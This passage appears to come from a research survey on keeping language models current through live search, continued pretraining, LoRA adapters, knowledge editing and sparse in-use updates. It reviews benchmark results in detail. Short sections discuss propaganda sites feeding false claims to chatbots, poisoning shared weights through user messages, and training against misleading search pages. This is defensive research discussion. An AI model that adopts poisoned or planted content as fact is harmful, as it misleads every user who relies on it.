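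People have observed the individual steps of such a loop on the real web. Machine-written text makes up a growing share of web corpora. Sadeghi describes chatbots repeating claims from Russian propaganda sites that pose as local American newspapers and use AI to produce some of their content. NewsGuard has also documented Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbot answers to support their own claims. These observations show that false material passes between models and websites in both directions. They don't trace one error through several generations of articles or measure whether it becomes more common. So far, the evidence on those questions comes from simulations like Liu's.

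Liu suggests that search systems should record which articles derive from which, so that ten rewrites of one account don't count as ten sources. This would help with honest publishers who label their sources. A propaganda network has an incentive to hide its sources, so the system would have to infer the common origin of its articles from the text.

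## Does live search keep a model up to date?

A search tool lets a model read text published after its knowledge cutoff without changing its weights. The model writes a query, receives a ranked list of results, opens some of the pages, reconciles the information in them and writes an answer. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can all do this.

Scores on questions about recent events have risen greatly. When RealTime QA, a test built from weekly news quizzes, began in 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60%. By 2024 the leaders scored in the low 80s (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*). *FreshLLMs*, which introduced the FreshQA question set, reported that every model of the time struggled with fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 with search later answered 86% of 49 fast-changing, multi-step FreshQA questions correctly (Hu, Singh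 and colleagues, 2026, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*).

### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on current news from 9 to 22 February 2026. For each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions a day from that day's articles. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions using their companies' own search tools, typically within 24 hours of the articles' publication.

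| Chatbot | All six services | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

On the English questions, the five newer models scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Grok 4's score fell the most without search, by 46 percentage points, and GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 points.

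A score near 57% without search is still surprisingly high for questions about that day's news, since guessing would give only 20%. If a model knew the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest, then $k + 0.2(1-k) = 0.57$, so $k$ would be about 46%. One reason is that new articles contain old facts, so the scores partly reflect what the models already knew. For example, one question asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence agency, and another asked how many viewers the 1990s drama *Dawson's Creek* had averaged.

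The answer options also raised accuracy. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The loss ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, though the ranking stayed the same. Options let a model rule out unlikely answers and can reveal a mistake, because a figure that matches none of them is probably wrong. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply options, so 71% is a better guide to ordinary use than 87%. However, the 71% figure comes from a single day, and other language models graded the answers.

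Choosing the BBC probably raised the scores too, because its stories are prominent on the web and other outlets usually cover the same events. Claude never cited the BBC, which restricts automated copying of its site, and GPT-5 almost never did, so both evidently found most of the answers elsewhere. Facts that only one small local paper had reported would be a harder test. The small gaps at the top of the table mean little, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and might have an advantage on its own phrasing. There is also no human score for comparison.

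### Knowing what to look up

Errors at each step add up. If each of the five steps succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure made the answer wrong, the model would be right about 90% of the time.

A model must first issue a search query, and it may not detect that it needs one. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight models on public figures who had died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' cutoffs. They asked about each change directly and also made a request that the change affected but did not mention. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book.

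Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model, with search off, named the outdated person all three times. If it still named that person with search on, it had either not found the news or not used it.

With the companies' own search tools and a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.4 was right on 100% of the direct questions about deaths and 92% of the indirect requests. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 97% and 69%. The median gap between direct questions and indirect requests across the models was 27.5 points for deaths and 15 points for departures from office. Models probably check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

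To see why the models failed, Phukan and colleagues also ran them with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the model made no query that could have revealed the death in at least three quarters of the failures involving deaths. Opus 4.7 didn't search for 23% of these requests, even at high reasoning. More reasoning helped almost entirely by making models more likely to search.

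These gaps are larger than they would be in a random sample of recommendations because of how the requests were selected. Even rare changes can spoil a long answer. If each of five recommended people has a 3% chance of having died since the model's cutoff, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is dead. Checking everything would take many searches, because a model would have to check every candidate and then every replacement. It makes more sense to check an assumption only when the probability that it has changed, multiplied by the harm of getting it wrong, outweighs the effort of a search.

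### Finding the right page

A sensible query can still return the wrong pages, which is probably the main reason all six chatbots in the February study did worst in Hindi. They averaged 79% in Hindi, compared with 89–91% for the other five services.

The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages with different details. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language shipping sources gave 10–12%. Search also improved GPT-5's score less in Hindi, by only about 15 points compared with 31 in English, although its score without search was around 60% in both languages.

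Suzgun and colleagues also note that answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, but this is weaker evidence because English Wikipedia accounted for only 3.1% of the citations. They sent all their queries from US servers, which may have favoured English pages, so users in India might get better results. BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the models in every language. This explains part of the gap, but even among education stories, Hindi trailed the other languages.

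The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. Hu and colleagues collected 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets. GPT-5.4 answered 49% correctly without search and 70% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36% with DuckDuckGo, which was worse than not searching. Most of the questions concern 2025, and GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff is August of that year, so poor search results probably replaced some correct answers it would have given without search. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model that answered only 17% correctly without search, improved with every search tool.

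### Reading and reconciling

Search results usually come with snippets, short extracts that may be out of date or leave out the answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of GPT-5.6, opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched.

In one of these cases, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

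Walters and colleagues also gave seven model configurations the same search results. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This gap alone doesn't prove that reading helps, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than others. A more direct experiment does show that reading helps. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page in the search results, and none when the researchers put that page in the prompt.

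Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page. To investigate, Walters and colleagues examined its activations on questions about footballers who had changed clubs. They converted the activations at each layer, or stage of processing, into scores for possible next words. In the failed cases, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the end. The page therefore influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. The prompts in this experiment also stated that the player was at the old club, so the page had to outweigh a false statement in the context as well as the model's old knowledge.

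Search agents sometimes skip useful pages because the search snippets show too little of their content. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes an agent that skipped a company's annual report because the snippet showed only the title and date. The figure the agent needed was deep inside the report. In other cases, the agent's text-only browser could not load the relevant part of a page.

A model that reads several pages has to reconcile them. In the February study, one question was about the budget per episode of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*. Claude found two sources that put it at less than 5 million Canadian dollars, the expected answer, and a third that gave "about $3.6 million". It chose 3.6 million Canadian dollars because that figure seemed more specific. But the BBC had given 3.6 million as the equivalent in US dollars, so Claude had probably confused the two currencies.

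Choosing the newest page often works, but a newer page may answer a slightly different question. To test when this rule fails, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly when given only the right evidence, 65% when outdated pages were added, and 56% when the added pages included some about slightly different questions, many of them newer than the right page. For a question about the record for Album of the Year awards, an outdated page listed two people tied at four wins, while a 2026 page named Taylor Swift as the record holder among artists only. Forged and redated pages reduced accuracy further.

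The newest figure is also wrong when a user asks about an earlier date. *LifeSearch* (2026) found that research agents sometimes used current web data even though the task specified an earlier cutoff.

### From evidence to answer

A model can find the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. When asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence agency, GPT-5 correctly explained that it was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, but submitted option A. Formatting mistakes of this general kind made up 9% of the errors in the February study. They matter less in conversation, where a user would see the explanation.

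Other mistakes are harder for users to spot, particularly in long reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. On claims with known answers, the specialists were right only 61% of the time. Four fifths of these claims contained planted errors. The specialists must have misjudged between about 24% and 49% of those, depending on how many of the other claims they got right.

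### Which step fails most often?

Suzgun and colleagues attribute most errors to retrieval. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories. In 39% of cases the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 33% it had found a related source with different details. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

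Hu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 18 failures by GPT-5.4 and 26 by Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checking whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only the right evidence, and again with the distracting pages added. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures involved a problem after retrieval and 28% involved a problem with the query or the search. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23%, and some failures by each model involved both kinds of problem. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

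Differences in the questions probably explain most of the disagreement. A typical BBC question is about one detail in one article, so a model needs to do little more than find that article. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions come from SealQA, which consists of questions revised until leading models consistently failed to answer them. The evidence on these questions tends to conflict, so finding the right page is not enough.

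The two studies also differ in where they draw the line between failing to find information and failing to choose correctly from what was found. In February, Gemini 3 Pro had to say how much American tariffs had raised in the previous year. The expected answer was $240 billion. Gemini found estimates of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, and chose the last. One could call this a failure to find the BBC's figure or a failure to choose among the figures it had found.

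Some of the errors are disputable. The BBC gave an audience of 125 million for the Super Bowl half-time show, and Gemini answered 135 million. But the sources Gemini found included Nielsen figures of about 125 million for the game's average audience and 128 million for the show's. The reference answer may also have been wrong, and better search would not bring a model closer to the truth on such a question.

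### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news, so Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots on questions that contained a mistake. Over four days, they altered one detail in each of 100 English questions and added a correct sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". The chatbots had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

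| Chatbot | Chose the right option | Flagged the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

One question described the death of Jesse Jackson Jr. at 84 and asked for his birth name, but the person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave a name for the son without mentioning the mistake.

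Gemini was the best at detecting false premises, but Grok chose the right option more often. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. They think Grok's search often found the right information even when Grok had not detected the error.

The scoring also contributes to this result. A chatbot counted as noticing if it flagged or corrected the mistake in its reasoning, and as accurate if it chose the sixth option. Gemini must therefore have flagged the mistake and then chosen another option on at least 25 of the 100 questions, and Claude on at least 32. Grok must have chosen the sixth option without flagging anything on at least 11. A program that always chose the sixth option would score 100% for accuracy and 0% for noticing.

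A chatbot that chooses another option can still be helpful. One altered question asked what share of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that corrected the attribution and then chose 53% would have told the user everything they needed but been marked wrong. The share of false premises flagged is probably the more useful number for users, though GPT-5 does badly on both measures.

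All 100 questions contained a mistake, and the ordinary questions had no sixth option. The results therefore don't show how often a cautious chatbot would reject a sound question.

### Is having the news enough to act on it?

An assistant that books a restaurant or plans a journey has to keep its plan valid until the task is done. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with a simulation based on map data from six cities. Agents could look up places, routes, weather and events, and the simulated clock moved forward as they acted. A typical task was to arrange a dinner for three people setting out from different places.

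For 149 tasks, Zhou and colleagues made a second version that started identically but changed along the way. The chosen restaurant might become unavailable, for instance, while another extended its hours. They tested three of the models under four conditions:

| Model | Nothing changes | Agent is told of the changes | Agent must find the changes | Unrelated changes also occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
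| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 15.4% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2% | 22.8% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Average | 21.9% | 16.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% |

Even when models were told what had changed, their average success rate fell by 5.6 points, although some of the changed tasks may have been harder to solve. It fell another 9.1 points, the largest single drop, when the models had to find the changes themselves. Adding unrelated changes lowered the average only slightly, but all nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested under the final two conditions did worse with them.

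The agents failed mostly because they stopped looking. Depending on the model, they made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the simulated time. After a change that mattered, only about 20% of runs included a query about what had changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept the most of its original success rate, averaged 26 queries per task when it had to find the changes, compared with about 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also needed to recheck the facts their plan depended on, since making more queries did not by itself guarantee success.

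Even in runs where the agent observed every relevant change, it decided correctly only 40–43% of the time. In more than a third of those runs, it reported the changes accurately but still made the wrong decision. Some of these failures come from the difficulty of the tasks, which were hard even when nothing changed.

These figures don't predict how often a real assistant would fail, because Zhou and colleagues designed the changes to affect the original solution, and most real dinner plans still work a few hours later. But the results do show that an agent can look up correct information that goes out of date before it acts.

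*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a more abstract test, run in February 2026. Models played a grid game in which the player collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. The player sees only nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the player's actions become less reliable or more costly.

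GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and grid size. The best model varied with grid size, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute to how well each strategy suited the conditions. Chance could also explain it, because each figure comes from 50 games and has a standard error of about 7 points. Most gaps between the leading models are smaller than two standard errors.

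The game is also less informative than LiveGeo about how much change hurts performance. The main comparison has no version in which the rules stay fixed, so it can't separate the effect of changing conditions from the effect of poor visibility. On the smallest grid, these four models took an average of 23 to 43 steps to win, so most of those wins probably came before the player's own abilities first changed.

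None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. These newer models may well search more persistently. GPT-5.4 did when Phukan and colleagues gave it more time to reason, and its accuracy with the shared search tool rose from 36% to 95% on requests affected by a recent death.

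## Can a model be retrained on new facts without losing old ones?

Search doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has to look up a new fact each time someone asks about it. Changing the weights would let the model state the fact without searching, but it can also damage older knowledge stored in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

### How learning one fact disturbs others

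Training changes the weights in small gradient steps. For a fact A with loss $L_A$, a step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L_A(\theta)$, the direction in which the loss on A falls fastest. The effect on another fact B is approximately

$$L_B(\theta - \eta\nabla L_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on B rises. The training step does not prevent this, because the training example contained only A.

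A simple memory shows how small disturbances add up. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns a key $k$, a vector of length 1 that represents a subject, into a value $Wk$ that represents the answer. Adding $rk^\top$ to $W$ corrects this answer by exactly $r$, but also changes the output for another key $k'$ by $r(k\cdot k')$. If $k\cdot k'$ is 0.1, the other answer moves by a tenth of the correction. A hundred such corrections in unrelated directions move it by about $0.1\sqrt{100} = 1$, as much as a full correction. Perpendicular keys would avoid this, but a space with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 of them.

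Freezing a model's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent the model from learning new facts. The usual compromise is replay, which mixes old training data with the new so that each update also trains the model on what it should keep.

### Continued pretraining

The most thorough method is to resume next-token training on newer text, usually with some replay of older text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated them on each of 113 later crawls in order. For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two simulated years.

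The table shows average perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months together.

| Method | Text from the newest month | Text from earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | −1.1% | +8.5% |
| Half new, half replayed | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Half new, half replayed, with step sizes that shrink over the years | +1.6% | −0.2% |
| Equal shares of every month so far | +4.5% | +0.1% |
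| Retraining from scratch about every two years | +3.8% | −0.3% |

Training only on new text gave the best results on the newest month and the worst on earlier ones. Giving every month an equal share of the training text favored old text too heavily, since by the hundredth month only 1% of the text was new. Drawing half of the training text from earlier months, while making progressively smaller updates to the model, worked nearly as well on old text as repeated retraining and better on new text, with 2.6 times less computation.

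That saving applies only if a developer needs a current model throughout the eleven years. The continued run processed 440 billion tokens, while the last retrained model processed 220 billion. A developer who needed just one model, in July 2024, could therefore have trained it from scratch with half the computation. That model would also have scored slightly higher on general tests, averaging 50.6% against the continued model's 49.3%.

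The best amount of old text to replay during training varied by subject. Compared with training on new text only, a mix of half new and half replayed text lowered perplexity by about 3% on the current documentation of NumPy, a software library from 1995. The same mix raised perplexity by a similar amount for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Leaving out replay did little harm on Wikipedia facts that had not changed, probably because newer web crawls repeat those facts.

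### New text, old labels

Pretraining on recent text doesn't guarantee that a model will do a particular task well on recent material. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) fine-tuned ten small models, with up to 354 million parameters, to analyse tweets. They compared training on labelled tweets that all predated the test tweets with training on the same number of labelled tweets, including some from the test period.

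Models given only old labels scored 4.5 points lower on detecting hate speech, 2.4 on spotting names, 1.7 on judging what a name refers to, and 0.8 on classifying topics. Sentiment scores did not drop. The hate speech test used tweets from March 2015, a period that all ten models' pretraining text covered, so recent pretraining text did not prevent the largest drop.

In the two tasks about names, only some models were pretrained on text that reached the test period. New labels improved name spotting by 3.5% in those models and by 3.8% in the others. For judging what a name refers to, the gains were 2.1% and 1.9%. The gains were similar in both groups, so recent pretraining does not seem to have solved the problem.

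Unlabelled text teaches a model which words occur together, $P(x)$, but little about which label annotators would give, $P(y \mid x)$. The model learns that from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning, which in this case were old. One test tweet, labelled "not hate speech", called a contestant on the television show *My Kitchen Rules* an awful person and welcomed her humiliation. All 30 training runs with old labels got it wrong, and all 30 with newer labels got it right. More pretraining might teach a model who the contestant is, but not how the annotators distinguish an insult from hate speech.

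Part of the drop came from differences in label frequency. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave the old and new training sets the same share of hateful tweets, the benefit of new labels fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. They matched the shares by discarding examples, which may also have reduced the benefit. The models are small classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to chat assistants, but a developer who updates an assistant's pretraining text and reuses old question-answer pairs could have the same problem.

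### Adapters

An adapter, as used for opinions in OpinionGPT, can also hold new facts. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, the adapter has 8,192 weights. The adapter therefore takes few resources to train, but it still affects every input $x$ for which $Ax$ is not zero, including inputs unrelated to the new facts.

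Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured the side effects of teaching Llama 3.1 8B new facts. They first asked the model 21,036 questions, using ten different prompts for each. It always answered 2,732 of them correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They then trained adapters on some of the facts it did not know.

| New facts in training | New facts learned | Reliably known facts lost completely | Refusals to answer |
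|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,189 |
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 758 |
| 10 | 100% | 409 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 392 | 0 |
| 100 | 98% | 314 | 1 |

After training on ten new facts, the model lost 15% of the facts it had reliably known, more than it lost after training on a hundred. With so few examples, it started to overuse one answer, the French town of Alençon, which it gave 9,393 times. It also stopped admitting when it didn't know something, so users would get wrong answers to questions it had previously said it couldn't answer.

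Mixing in known facts reduced the damage but slowed learning. When trained on 3,000 new facts alone, the model learned 98% of them and got worse on 23.5% of the questions. With ten known facts added for each new one, it got worse on 14.9% of the questions but learned 48% of the new facts in the same number of passes through the data.

Retaining facts is harder still when they arrive one at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. By the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts if each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples. In another experiment, using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of an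 earlier one by 38 percentage points, while varying the earlier fact's own examples made no clear difference. Repeating one statement may cause more forgetting partly because it changes the weights more.

Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after retraining on only 20 facts.

Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. When the model had learned facts by repetition but could no longer use them in any answer, the statements of those facts still kept a median of 69% of their increase in log-probability from training. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The model may therefore have retained the old facts but answered with the newest one, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the old facts could be recovered.

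Adapters can handle much longer sequences of changes under other conditions. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) trained on large batches, using 506,035 questions based on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. Ordinary adapters helped for about the first 100,000 changes, after which accuracy fell towards or below its starting level. Averaging each new adapter with the earlier ones, with a limited weight on the new one, largely prevented this decline.

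### Editing single facts

Direct editing aims to change one fact without a general training run. "Locate-then-edit" methods treat certain layers of the model as a memory like the simple one above. To change the president of a country, for example, the program records a key $k$, the model's activations at the last token of the country's name. It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new president's name. The correction $r$ is the difference between this value and the old one.

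The program now needs a change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes all the corrections $r_i$ but barely affects a sample of existing keys $k^0_j$. It finds one by minimising

$$\sum_i \|\Delta k_i - r_i\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \|\Delta k^0_j\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i r_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top + \lambda\sum_j k^0_j (k^0_j)^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

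This works well for a batch, but news arrives continually. Some editing methods treat each edit separately and protect only the original keys, so later edits damage earlier ones. In Thede and colleagues' test, three well-known methods broke down within the first few hundred edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links such breakdowns to repeated edits disrupting a few dominant weight-matrix directions on which general abilities depend.

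Liu, Liu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived an update that gives the same result after each edit as making all the edits so far in one batch. They also proved that, if the keys and corrections stay within fixed bounds, the total weight change does too, however many edits follow. For older methods, the corresponding limit grows with the number of edits or with its logarithm.

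They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time, using CounterFact, a standard set of invented changes:

| Edits made | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the question is rephrased | Keeps its answers to unrelated questions | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The stability is an advance on methods that broke down after hundreds of edits. But about half the edits did not carry over to a rephrased question, and the score for unrelated questions is very low. Taken literally, it means that more than 90% of those answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with the steady general knowledge score. The comparison omits the unedited model's score, so part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the scores after 10,000 edits were higher, at 84.5% for rephrased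 questions and 37.2% for unrelated ones.

An edit takes little compute compared with pretraining. Most of the effort probably goes into preparation, because someone has to identify each changed fact and write it as a subject and an answer.

### Updating weights while the model is in use

A deployed model could also take a gradient step as soon as it encounters a new fact. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to limit forgetting by changing very few weights at each step. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, and each token reads from only a small number of them.

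For every new fact, the method counts which slots the model reads and gives each slot a score:

$$\text{score} = (\text{share of reads for this fact}) \times \log\frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and $n$ is the number of them that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, while the logarithm is 4.6 for a slot that only nine use. The method then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else unchanged, which protects slots used for general purposes such as grammar.

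Lin and colleagues taught a language model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, which taught it at least as many of the new facts as the other methods did. This is the most encouraging result for models that learn while in use, but the model is small and needs a special memory layer from the start.

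Other systems also change their weights during use, but not all of them store lasting facts. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes "fast weights", which change as the model reads one text while its pretrained weights stay fixed. These act more like context than a permanent update. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TTRL, which derives a training signal from the model's own answers to unlabelled questions. This can improve a skill, but it can't teach a model an election result that none of its answers reflect.

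Permanently updating a model's weights during use also creates problems beyond the computation required. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews and external approvals for a particular set of weights. Once the weights change, those checks no longer describe the model in use. And if users' messages can change weights that everyone shares, a false message can mislead everyone, much as poisoned training data can.

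### Training against misleading pages

A developer can also retrain a model to withstand false pages in its search results. This is the same adversarial training used against altered inputs, except that the attacker adds false pages to the context instead of changing words.

Training a model to resist false pages could easily make it reject correct new information, because a true report of a recent change also contradicts the model's weights. If every contradicting page in training is false, the model can get a perfect training score by always answering from its weights when a page contradicts them. It would then reject every report of a change after its cutoff.

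A less extreme mix can still cause the problem. Suppose a page's date, publisher and wording are three times as likely for a true report as for a false one. If 10% of the contradicting pages in training are true, the odds that this page is true are $\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 3 = \frac13$, so the model learns to reject pages like it. But the model should accept the page if 60% of contradicting pages are true in real use, because the odds are then $\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times 3 = 4.5$.

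When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist falsehoods in conversation, it became almost impossible to correct. Training it to accept valid corrections as well largely prevented this. There is less evidence for search results. The questions in *EchoSpec* had fixed answers, so its training experiment does not show how the more resistant model would respond when a fact has really changed. Training data should therefore include true updates that look much like the false pages, so that the model has to judge the source and date instead of only whether there is a conflict.

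### Does a new fact change its consequences?

When a country gets a new prime minister, the answers to many other questions change too, and weight updates often fail to change those answers in the model. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked for the fact itself and also whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After training by repetition, the share of answers that at least stated the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question correctly. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Varied restatements and recall questions were enough to close most of the gap, even without examples that worked through a fact's consequences.

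Combining two new facts is harder. Thede and colleagues asked questions that needed two of the updated Wikidata facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. Accuracy barely improved with any method, including retrieval from a store of the updates.

A language model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared models fine-tuned on invented descriptions of people. When asked to name the person who fitted a description, GPT-3 was right 97% of the time if the training sentence had put the description first, but never if it had put the name first. A masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, scored 97% and 92% respectively. It had only 1.1 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the training objective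 mattered far more than size here.

Nie and colleagues also suggest that diffusion models degrade less on newer text. On text from 2024, an ordinary model's perplexity was 56% higher than on its original test text, and a diffusion model's was 34% higher. But the two sets of text came from different collections, and studies that isolated the effect of time found rises of only 6–16%, so most of the 56% rise is probably due to the change of collection. The diffusion model also needed 16 times as much computation to match the ordinary model on the original text.

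### Which method suits which change?

| Method | Speed | Main cost | Reach | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Slow; monthly in Li and colleagues' simulation | Billions of tokens per update | Probably the widest, since new text also discusses consequences | Return to an earlier version and lose everything learned since |
| Adapters | One short training run per batch of facts | Writing varied examples; loss of known facts | Good for single facts with varied examples, poor for combinations | Remove the adapter, unless it has been merged |
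| Direct editing | One fact at a time, almost at once | Preparing each edit; changes to unrelated answers | Often fails even when the question is rephrased | Recompute the change without that edit |
| Sparse updates in use | One step per fact | A special memory layer; repeating earlier safety checks | Unclear | Restore saved slots, if no later fact has changed them |

The editing formula allows unusually precise reversal. Each edit adds one term to each of the two sums over edits, so a developer who has kept those terms can subtract them and recompute $\Delta$. Edits may be reversible even without these records. O'Neill and colleagues cite *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), in which blocking fewer than 10% of the edited weights undid more than 70% of edits made with two older methods.

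Continued pretraining is the best-supported choice for the many small changes that build up over months. Adapters suit a specialised body of knowledge that a developer may want to switch off again. Editing is harder to recommend for more than a few simple corrections until its effect on unrelated answers is clearer. For a fact that changed this morning, putting a reliable page in the context is quicker than any of these methods and much easier to undo.

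## How should robustness be tested when the world and the attacker both change?

A benchmark score measures how a model did on particular material from particular dates, but people mostly use it to predict how the model will do on later material, sometimes when others are trying to mislead it. A good test therefore needs recent questions, answers the model can't already have seen, and attackers who adjust to the model's replies.

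### Why a score pooled over many years misleads

Suppose a benchmark contains questions from ten years, and a model's score rises by one point from each year's questions to the next. Its ten-year average is 5.5 points below what it should score on the eleventh year's questions, while its score on the tenth year's questions is only one point below.

The latest score has a drawback, which is that it rests on fewer questions and so varies more by chance. Let $b$ be the yearly change, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random variation in each year's score, and $n$ the number of years. The expected squared errors in predicting the next year are

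$$\text{latest: } b^2 + 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{average: } \Big(\frac{b(n+1)}{2}\Big)^2 + \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big).$$

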